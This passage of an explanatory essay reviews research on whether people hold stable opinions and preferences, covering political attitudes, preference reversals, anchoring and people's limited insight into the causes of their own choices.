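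Changes in trust are hard to interpret because trust depends on beliefs about other people as well as on preferences. In a common experiment, a player can send money to a stranger, who receives a larger sum and may return some of it. If Ravi sends £8 one year and £3 the next, he may have become less generous, or he may expect less back because someone cheated him in between. Asking him to give money away with no prospect of a return would isolate his generosity better, though his income could still have changed. We can't infer how reliable any of these measures would be from the reliability of risk measures.

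### Do people have lasting political opinions?

Political scientists have also disagreed for decades about whether unstable answers come from the people or from the measurements. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. Answers two years apart correlated almost as weakly as answers four years apart, so people were not gradually changing their minds, which would have made the correlation fall further over the longer gap. In a passage that Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote, Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs", even about issues that politicians had fought over for years. On his account, many of their answers were non-attitudes, which are responses picked almost at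 random by people who have no opinion on the matter.

But fixed opinions measured with vague questions would produce the same flat pattern. If asked whether the government should do more for the poor, a voter who wants more money for schools in poor areas and less for cash benefits could honestly answer yes one year and no the next. Achen (1975) used a model to estimate how much error vague questions and answer categories caused, and concluded that this error explained nearly all of the inconsistency.

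If people's answers shift because of measurement error, averaging several answers should give a more stable measure. Averaging four questions with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so if each question has a reliability of 0.5, the average has a reliability of 0.8. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on broad areas such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. They found that people's positions were much more stable than single answers had suggested, and argued that the usual picture of incoherent voters came from measurement error.

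But averaging removes random variation whatever its source. Zaller and Feldman thought that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If so, the variation comes from the voter, and it averages out just as the effects of bad wording do. A steady average may also show only that a voter leans left on the economy, even if she has no settled view on any particular policy.

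In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) tried to tell the two explanations apart. They used American and British surveys that interviewed the same people more than once and asked them to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. They counted someone as knowing where the parties stood on an issue if that person placed the more left-wing one to the left of its rival in both interviews. If vague questions cause the instability, the answers of people who know this should be about as unstable as the answers of people who don't, since everyone answers the same questions.

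On scales that averaged four economic questions, the average correlation between interviews was 0.82 for people who placed the parties correctly on all four and 0.34 for those who placed them correctly on none. Averaging four questions instead of using one raised the correlation for the whole sample by only 0.18. Freeder and colleagues concluded that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

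The result held when Freeder and colleagues counted who stayed on the same side of the scale instead of using correlations. This check matters because people who know the parties' positions may also hold more extreme views, and a wider spread of views raises a correlation. They also compared each person's answers across issues, in case knowledgeable people just answer surveys more carefully. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she didn't, which general carefulness can't explain.

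A defender of Achen could reply that a question may be vaguer to some people than to others. A voter who knows what the parties are fighting about may also know what "guaranteed jobs" refers to, while a voter who doesn't has to guess each time she is asked. *Static stability and evolving constraint* also disagrees with the pessimistic view. It analysed panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and found surprising stability at every level of political sophistication. This may not directly contradict the result from Freeder and colleagues, since they found that general political knowledge predicts stability much less well than knowing where the parties stand.

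Even stable answers may not reflect a person's own views. Freeder and colleagues found that people who knew the parties' positions tended to give stable answers only when they agreed with their own party. Some of them may have chosen the party because they cared about the issue. Others may have no view of their own and repeat the party's position, in which case their answers would stay the same only as long as that position did. But on abortion and on busing to desegregate schools, even people who didn't know the parties' positions gave moderately stable answers. So party cues can't be the only source of lasting opinions, at least on issues that are easy to understand or that concern familiar social groups.

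## Does the way a question is asked decide the answer?

Sometimes it does, especially when the options are close in value or the answer has to be a price. Theories of choice usually assume that equivalent ways of asking about two options should produce the same ranking, which is called procedure invariance. If Nora would choose flat A over flat B, she should also be willing to pay more rent for A, and she should reject B if asked which flat to rule out.

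If elicitation (any procedure used to find out what someone prefers, such as asking for a choice, a rating or a price) only reveals preferences people already have, switching procedures shouldn't shift their answers in a particular direction. Noise will still produce occasional mismatches between answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for such a push. They gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

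- *Safe bet:* a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- *Long shot:* a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safe bet about half the time but usually asked more for the long shot. Of these students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

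On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the expected value for long shots and 7 cents less for safe bets. Someone who priced the pair above this way would ask $7.50 for the long shot and $3.88 for the safe bet. Suppose she chose the safe bet over the long shot. If her prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should be willing to pay $7.50 for the long shot, trade it for the safe bet, and sell the safe bet for $3.88, losing $3.62 in all.

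Random error is a poor explanation for this. Say Nora prefers the safe bet, but makes a mistake with probability e whenever she chooses or prices. She chooses correctly and prices wrongly with probability (1 - e) × e, and chooses wrongly and prices correctly with the same probability. So reversals in the two directions should be equally common, and the same is true if she prefers the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments gave a different result:

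| Experiment | Chose the safe bet: how often they priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: how often they priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices for bets they really played | 56% | 11% |

Noise could still explain the first row if the students priced accurately but chose almost at random. But they didn't think they were choosing at random. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and the average was 2.94. Their ratings were just as high for choices that their prices later contradicted.

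Repeating the questions gives a better test. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, asked people to choose between £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years, and to say what each payment would be worth to them in cash today. The payments were hypothetical, and each question came up four times, mixed in with others. Of the 102 people they analysed, 53 chose the earlier payment all four times, but 38 of those 53 valued the later one more highly, based on the median of their four valuations of each. A researcher would have concluded that these 38 people firmly preferred the earlier payment after asking only for choices, but the later one after asking only for values.

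### Paying people to be careful

Many economists suspected that people reversed because nothing was at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic had tried to address this objection in their third experiment, where 14 students considered each pair three times and then played their bets on a roulette wheel for real money. To get honest prices, the experimenter spun the wheel to produce an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played it. Overstating the price is a mistake under these rules, because a student who thinks a bet is worth $4 but asks for $6 will miss an offer of $5.

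In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried again to remove preference reversals with incentives. They found that reversals became more common when people's answers affected their pay. The size of the increase depends on how one counts reversals, but the incentives clearly didn't get rid of them.

Experience of gambling didn't remove preference reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their experiment with customers of a Las Vegas casino. The customers also reversed their preferences, both when the bets favoured the player and when they favoured the house.

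### Why the prize counts for more in a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. If they adjust too little, they overprice bets with large prizes. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize doesn't dominate it.

Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses did not affect which bet they priced higher. The larger the long shot's prize was compared with the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher, but this had no effect on their choices. The weight students gave to losses and prizes therefore depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

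A change in weights doesn't always change the order. Suppose flat A scores 8 for light and 4 for location, flat B scores 5 and 8, and Nora gives light a weight of w and location a weight of 1 - w. Then

A's score = 8w + 4(1 - w) = 4 + 4w

B's score = 5w + 8(1 - w) = 8 - 3w

A has the higher overall score if w is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. If choosing a flat leads Nora to give light a weight of 0.65, and naming a rent leads her to give it 0.50, she will choose A but offer a higher rent for B. If both weights are above 0.57, she will favour A in both tasks. If A also scored 9 for location, it would beat B whatever the weights were. So the question can decide the answer only when each option is better in some respect and the weights in the two tasks fall on opposite sides of the value at which the options tie.

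Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tried to find out which answer was to blame. They added a sure amount of money that lay between a person's two prices. For the person who chose the safe bet but priced the bets at $3.88 and $7.50, this could be $5. She then chooses between each bet and the $5:

| Safe bet or $5? | Long shot or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
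| $5 | $5 | She priced the long shot too high |
| Safe bet | Long shot | She priced the safe bet too low |
| Safe bet | $5 | She did both |
| $5 | Long shot | Her choices go in a circle |

Tversky and colleagues attributed nearly two-thirds of the reversals to overpriced long shots alone, and no more than 10% to circular choices. The remaining quarter or so involved underpriced safe bets, with or without an overpriced long shot. Their explanation was scale compatibility, meaning that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes in dollars therefore count for more when the answer is also in dollars. The pattern was similar with delayed payments, where they attributed about 55% of reversals to overvaluing the later payment and 15% to circular choices.

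Economists widely accepted this diagnosis, but Li and Loomes point out that it left out just under half of the reversals between gambles and almost two-thirds of those between delayed payments. It also can't detect an overpriced safe bet. If the safe bet in the example is worth only $3 to someone who prices it at $3.88, she will take the $5, just as she would if her price were right.

To avoid these problems, Li and Loomes worked out what each delayed payment was worth to people from 44 choices between it and various sums of cash today. They compared these values with the ones people stated directly. People stated an average value of £1,245 for the earlier payment, compared with £879 based on their choices. For the later payment, the averages were £1,500 and £892. So people overvalued both payments when stating values directly, but the later one by more.

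Li and Loomes also found more circular choices. Even when values were worked out from people's choices and differences of £25 or less were ignored, 29 people usually chose the earlier payment although the later one was worth more to them, and only one person did the opposite. Dohmen and Gerasimou found hardly any consistently circular choices between lotteries, so how often people choose this way may depend on the options. Choosing between cash today and a delayed payment may also be partly a pricing task, since one option is just a sum of money. If so, the effect of pricing could have influenced the choices too.

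### Choosing and rejecting

With two options, asking people which one to reject should give the same result as asking which one to choose. The percentage of a large group that chooses an option and the percentage of a similar group that rejects it should therefore add up to about 100%. The psychologist Eldar Shafir challenged this in 1993 with problems in which one option was unremarkable and the other had both striking strengths and striking weaknesses. In a problem about child custody, 64% of one group awarded custody to the parent with the striking features, but 55% of another group denied custody to the same parent, for a total of 119%.

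Shafir's explanation was that people look for strengths when asked which option to choose and weaknesses when asked which to reject, and the striking option has more of both.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, put all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people online, after registering their predictions and methods in advance. These are the totals for the striking option in the seven problems with two options:

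| Problem | Shafir (1993) | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of a child | 119% | 102% |
| Holiday | 115% | 96% |
| University course | 110% | 95% |
| First pair of lotteries | 125% | 113% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% |
| Election candidate | 113% | 80% |

The effect replicated only in the two lottery problems. It clearly reversed in the election problem and in the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, and the other four problems showed no reliable effect. An earlier replication project, Many Labs 2, had also failed to reproduce the custody result. Shafir replied that the project had tested only one of his problems and hadn't varied the order of the options, but Chandrashekar and colleagues addressed both objections.

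The wording of the question still affected people's answers in the replication, but not in the way Shafir predicted. When asked to choose an election candidate, 9% of people picked the striking one, but when asked to reject one, 29% kept him. In the second pair of lotteries, 85% chose the striking option and 67% kept it. In both cases, the majority was larger when people were choosing than when they were rejecting. This fits Douglas Wedell's 1997 theory that people feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting it, and so give more weight to whatever difference they see between the options.

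Both shifts could also be explained by mistakes, if about a quarter of the people asked to reject an option clicked on the one they liked instead. But that is a lot of mistakes, and the findings stayed the same when Chandrashekar and colleagues left out people who failed attention checks.

### Prices from a social security number

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that even an obviously irrelevant number could change what people would pay. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, reproduces their results. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might decide whether they really bought something, but not the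 price they would pay for it. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered about three times as much for most products as students in the lowest fifth:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Still, students in every fifth offered more on average for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. It affects preferences as well as prices, because a price reflects a preference between a product and money. Offered a choice between the keyboard and $30, a typical student in the lowest fifth should take the money, and one in the highest fifth should take the keyboard.

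Another of their experiments used an unpleasant noise, because nobody knows the market price of listening to one. People heard a sample, said whether they would listen to it again for a certain sum, and then named the payment they would want for different lengths of time. They wanted 59.6 cents on average if they had first considered 50 cents, and 39.8 if they had first considered 10. People still wanted more for longer noises: 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. Raising the stakes tenfold made no difference.

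These effects look less impressive now than they did in 2003. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tested prices for ordinary goods and lotteries and found very weak effects or none. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect. An arbitrary number may sometimes influence a price, but we shouldn't assume that it usually triples the price.

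### Made up, discovered or already there?

Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct many of their preferences, using whatever method the question suggests. Plott replied in 1996 that people do have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, and that their early answers are often mistakes. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson suggested in 2008 that some preferences are inherent, so someone may be disposed to love a product she has never come across and find out only when she tries it. He accepted that people construct many of their answers, but thought researchers had exaggerated this by studying difficult trade-offs.

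Slovic's view explains the reversals well, since it predicts that the features that matter most will change with the task. It can also explain why people are consistent within each task. Li and Loomes's participants may have constructed the same preference for the earlier payment each time they chose, because they used the same method each time. So even though people usually repeat their choices, they may not be looking up a stored preference. But people can't be making up everything, since they want more money to listen to a longer noise and prefer more money to less however the question is asked.

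Plott's view fits the evidence from markets better than the evidence from single interviews. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, studied markets and incentives using experiments with repetition and feedback. In some experiments of this kind, reversals have become about equally common in both directions, as we would expect from ordinary noise. The casino customers are harder for Plott to explain, because they had plenty of practice at gambling, though perhaps little at setting prices for bets. Slovic reported in 1986 that most people who reverse stand by both answers when someone points out the conflict, which is odd if one answer was a mistake.

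It is also unclear what people learn from feedback. Someone who takes part in a series of auctions finds out what other people will pay, and may move her own price towards theirs. Her answers would then become more consistent without getting any closer to a preference she had all along. She also can't learn from losing a gamble whether she was right to prefer it. She probably learns more from tasting an unfamiliar food, because she finds out directly whether she likes it.

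Simonson's view fits the fact that people know whether they like some things before they know how much. Everyone in the noise experiment presumably disliked the noise, even if they had no idea how much they should be paid to hear it. But sometimes even whether people like something depends on the question. Ariely and his colleagues asked some students whether they would pay $10 to hear Ariely read poetry for ten minutes, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $10. The first group then offered money for shorter readings, and the second group asked to be paid. Simonson could reply that none of them had heard Ariely read, so they lacked the experience that would reveal any inherent liking. But this reply is nearly always available, so his view is hard to test unless researchers say in advance how much experience is enough.

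The most plausible view combines parts of all three. People usually know that they want more light, less noise and more money, but they often haven't settled how much of one they would trade for another. The way a question is asked has the most influence on these trade-offs. With practice, people may settle on consistent trade-offs, but these needn't be ones they had in mind before.

### When the question matters less

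Incentives alone don't make people's answers agree, but several other things help. Lichtenstein and Slovic found fewer of the usual reversals with buying prices than with selling prices, because people no longer asked for huge sums for long shots. This was partly offset by more reversals in the other direction, since the prices were now closer together and small errors could change their order. It also helps to have people value a bet by naming an equally good chance of a fixed prize instead of a sum of money. Ordinary noise in their choices can then account for much of the remaining reversal.

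The way a question is asked probably also matters less when the options differ more in value. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the expected values of their bets. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer over choices that they later contradicted with their prices, which suggests that many of those choices were difficult. The researchers attribute the pattern to a combination of noisy evaluation and people's tendency to overprice long shots.

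Familiarity should also make a choice harder to sway. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning already knows what it costs and how much she likes it, so an arbitrary number has less influence on her. Nora's choice of a flat is easier to sway because she rarely rents one, each flat is better in some respects, and the letting agent can decide whether to ask which one she likes or what she would pay.

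## Can people tell what caused their choice?

A student who offers $50 for a keyboard partly because her social security number ends in 90 will probably explain the offer by talking about the keyboard. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people generally explain their choices this way, using common sense rather than observing their own minds.

The argument goes like this:

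1. People often can't say what influenced a judgement or choice. Sometimes they never noticed the influence, and sometimes they noticed it but deny that it made a difference.
2. They still answer readily when someone asks them why. They tend to name plausible causes, including some that had no effect.
3. Outsiders who only hear a description of the situation name the same causes and make the same mistakes.
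4. So people probably explain themselves as an outsider would, by asking what usually leads to that kind of choice.
5. They arrive at correct explanations in the same way, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

This claim is about mental processes, not mental contents. Nora may know better than anyone what she feels, thinks, plans and attends to, but be unable to observe how the light, or the order of the viewings, made her like flat A. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an acquaintance who had just recalled his mother's maiden name and thought he knew how. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that was only an intermediate result, and it didn't explain how he had recalled his uncle's name. The distinction between process and content is less clear than it looks, though, because someone who could report every intermediate result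 would have described much of what we ordinarily call the process.

### Stockings and detergents

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, and most seemed puzzled by the question. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident during a failed attempt to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

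The stockings were identical, so differences in quality can't explain the pattern. Some of the denials may still have been true, because some people would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, and those who picked the leftmost pair presumably weren't drawn to the right.

In another experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs before a word association test. One pair was "ocean-moon", which Nisbett and Wilson hoped would bring Tide to mind when the students had to name a detergent. The eight pairs of this kind doubled how often students gave the target words, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

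When the experimenter asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson compared these reports with an estimate of how many students each pair had influenced. If 20% of students name Tide after learning the pair, and 10% of other students name it too, the pair influenced about 10%, so about 10% should report an influence. The number who reported one ranged from 0% to 244% of the number influenced, depending on the word, so some real effects went unreported and others were claimed by far more students than could have experienced them. The same estimate suggests that, on average, half of the students who gave a target word after learning its pair would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may often have been the right explanation.

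People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact. In a similar study, students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside rated it no lower than other students did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings.

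Sometimes people can't tell what changed their opinion because they don't notice that it changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), who put high school students into small groups to discuss busing to integrate schools. Everyone in a group shared the same opinion except one student, whom the experimenters had planted to argue against it. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. They then recalled having opposed it all along, although the experimenters had said they would check these memories against the students' original answers.

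### When outsiders give the same answers

If people explain their choices by common sense, someone who never faced the choice should be able to explain it just as well. Researchers can test this with an observer comparison, which measures whether people explain their own choices better than informed outsiders do.

In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The files varied in whether they described her as very attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Observers, who saw no file, answered questions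 such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for her.

To find the real effect of the coffee, say, Nisbett and Bellows compared the average ratings of readers whose files did and didn't mention it. They then correlated the averages across the five factors:

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
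| Liking | 0.89 | -0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers correctly reported what affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials should count, and the observers did just as well (0.98). On the other ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

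But two people can agree because they are both right. Suppose Nora noticed her mood lift as she walked into flat A's bright living room, while a stranger who knows that she works from home guesses that she chose the flat for its light. They give the same answer, though only the stranger is guessing. So when people explain their choices no more accurately than outsiders do, they may still have used introspection, even though their reports can be explained without it.

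A rough calculation shows where this matters. If the readers and observers had nothing in common except that both were tracking the real effects, then we would expect

agreement = readers' accuracy × observers' accuracy

For intelligence, this gives 0.94 × 0.98, or about 0.92. The observed agreement was 0.99, so most of it could have come from both groups being right. For sympathy, if we assume the observers were as accurate as the readers, it gives 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02, but the observed agreement was 0.84. The two groups must have shared something else, most likely the same mistaken ideas about what makes people seem sympathetic. So almost all the support for Nisbett and Wilson's argument comes from the shared mistakes rather than the correct answers.

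### What averages can hide

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows and found what they considered clear evidence that people do have access to their mental processes.

One weakness of the original analysis is that it compares averages. Suppose good looks make half the readers like the applicant two points more and the other half two points less, and every reader reports her reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. Observers who think looks make no difference will also average zero, so they will seem as accurate as the readers, although they are wrong about every reader.

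Averaging can't explain everything in the table, however. If all the readers had described their own reactions correctly, their average report would have matched the average effect, and for three of the four ratings it didn't. A better defence of the readers is that each correlation rests on only five factors. If we treat those five as a sample of everything that might have influenced the ratings, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.85 to 0.91. To do better, researchers would need to estimate the effects for each person separately, which Nisbett and Bellows could not do because each woman read only one file. (Later researchers have measured attribute weights person by person.)

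Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their view in a way that nothing could falsify. The complaint is understandable, because Nisbett and Wilson treat people's wrong explanations of themselves as evidence against introspection but attribute the right ones to common sense. If someone explains herself better than an observer does, they can attribute that to private facts, such as knowing that she has always loathed strangers who slap her on the back. But they did suggest tests that could have counted against their view. A researcher could ask a stockbroker how much weight he gives to each fact about a company, and how much his neighbour gives it. If his account of himself predicted his own judgements much better than his account of his neighbour did, he would seem to know something about himself beyond the rules of his trade.

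Research along these lines eventually stalled. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes the psychologist Peter White, who thought the original proposal was untestable because nobody could establish how much introspection contributes to a report, or even agree on how process differs from content.

### When people can report what they were thinking

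Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, asked a more manageable question: what would a person have to remember to answer correctly? In their model, whatever people attend to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. People can report those items reliably while they are still there. Some also enter long-term memory, where retrieval is slower and less reliable.

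Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might work out that 7 times 45 is 315, remember that while she works out 10 times 45, and then add the two results. She can report these steps because she attended to them. When she adds 3 and 4, she has no steps to report, because the answer comes straight from memory. Practice can also make steps unreportable, as people come to perform them automatically.

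The best method, on this account, is to have people think aloud while they work, or to ask what they remember immediately afterwards. Such reports can match behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people said on each trial where they were going to put the card, and they put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. This strongly suggests that their stated rules were related to their actions, though it doesn't prove that the rules caused them.

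Ericsson and Simon thought most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review had asked for information that participants never had, had encouraged them to theorise, or had waited too long to ask. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, for example, people took a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling, and then tolerated four times as much electric current as people who had no pill to blame for those feelings. The experimenter told them they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical participant said that he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. He couldn't have remembered why he differed from the average, because he had never compared himself with anyone.

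The interviewer in the stockings study asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice, so the complaint about delay doesn't apply. Ericsson and Simon can still explain the result, because shoppers who never attended to the position of the stockings had nothing to remember about its effect. Both sides would therefore expect shoppers to fail to report the effect of position, and they disagree mainly about how much of an ordinary decision people attend to.

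Ericsson and Simon also interpret an experiment from 1931 differently from Nisbett and Wilson. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord, typically within 45 seconds, and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it said the solution had come to them all at once, so the hint may have passed through their attention too briefly to leave a memory. Nisbett and Wilson emphasise that when Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all of them said it had helped and denied that the real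 one had. So even the people who correctly mentioned the swinging cord may have been guessing.

### Did the shoppers face the wrong question?

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that psychologists have exaggerated the role of unconscious influences, partly because they used inadequate tests of awareness. A test can be inadequate because it asks about the wrong cause, as the stocking experiment may have done. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people were shopping around, passing over the items they saw first in favour of later ones. A shopper who works from left to right and takes the last pair unless it seems worse doesn't care which side it is on. She could truthfully deny that its position mattered, but might have said yes if asked whether she favoured the last pair she looked at.

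This would explain the denials, but not why nobody mentioned the order in answer to the first, open question. People may have kept quiet about it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accept some of Newell and Shanks's advice about method but think the two are too sceptical about unconscious processes. An inadequate test leaves open whether people were aware of an influence.

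A more basic objection is that the stocking experiment didn't test introspection at all. *Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and retrospection. A shopper might observe herself comparing two pairs, finding the second softer and settling on it. Those events make up her decision. If the second pair seemed softer because she touched it later, that is a cause of the decision, and she could describe the decision accurately without knowing about it. The interviewer also asked for her reasons after she had chosen, so she may have answered by remembering or reasoning.

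This seems a fair criticism of anyone who cites the stockings as proof that people can't observe their own decisions. But it does little to support the shopper's explanation. An accurate description of how soft the rightmost pair seemed doesn't explain why so many people chose it. The article's distinction defends introspection by narrowing what it is supposed to reveal, so people still have to learn many of the causes of their choices in some other way.

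### Explaining what the other hand did

Some of the most vivid examples of people wrongly explaining their own behaviour come from "split-brain" patients. To control these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In these patients, each half of the brain receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Usually only the left half can speak.

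In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once: a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that was speaking hadn't seen the snow. It had seen the claw and the shovel, and he came up with a story that connected them.

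This is confabulation, a sincere explanation of one's own choice or behaviour that is not based on its actual cause. A confabulated explanation can be true by luck, as P.S.'s would have been if he had guessed that the shovel was for clearing snow. Nisbett and Wilson come close to saying that everyone confabulates, though often correctly.

The experiment shows that someone can fluently explain an action without access to its cause, and without seeming to notice that he is guessing. It can't show how often people with intact brains do this. P.S. lacked the information because a surgeon had cut the connection that normally carries it between the two halves of the brain, so his speaking half was explaining what the other half had done. In an intact brain the two halves share information, so if Nora fails to notice why she chose flat A, it must be for some other reason, such as never having paid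 attention to the cause. The evidence also comes from a small number of patients, most of whom had lived with severe epilepsy for years.

Johansson and colleagues point out that researchers can easily check the facts and reject a patient's explanation when it is badly out of touch with reality, but ordinary explanations are nearly always plausible. Researchers therefore need reports they know to be wrong for comparison, which Johansson's group tried to obtain by secretly swapping people's choices.

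### How often are people wrong?

We can't answer this from the 1977 experiments, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would misjudge what influenced them. They were surprisingly bad at finding them, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected to be harmless had one. On the whole, they predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them. This fits their view that everyone relies on the same common sense, but it also means that the situations were a haphazard sample of everyday choices.

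The experiments show that people can be aware of both a cause and their choice, yet miss the connection seconds later. People are most likely to miss causes that seem too trivial or odd to count as reasons, such as the order in which they saw things. When a cause is obvious and plausible, they should usually identify it, as when a woman knows she dislikes a stranger because he hit her.

Light is an obvious and plausible reason to take a flat, so Nora would probably mention it if it had influenced her, but she might well mention it even if it hadn't. Suppose she would cite the light 90% of the time if it had decided the matter and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the light had decided it should then raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing her answer. Her answer would be much better evidence if she rarely cited the light when it hadn't influenced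 her, but the 1977 experiments don't show how often people like Nora make that mistake. They also don't show whether she would have done better if she had been warned to watch her own thoughts during the viewing. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that testing whether people can ever observe these processes would require interrupting them mid-decision or coaching them in introspection, and they had done neither.

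## Do people notice when their choice is swapped for another?

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

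People objected immediately to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. The figure rises to 26% at most if we include people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some people had only two seconds to look at each pair of faces, but even those who had unlimited time to compare two dissimilar faces caught no more than 27% of the swaps.

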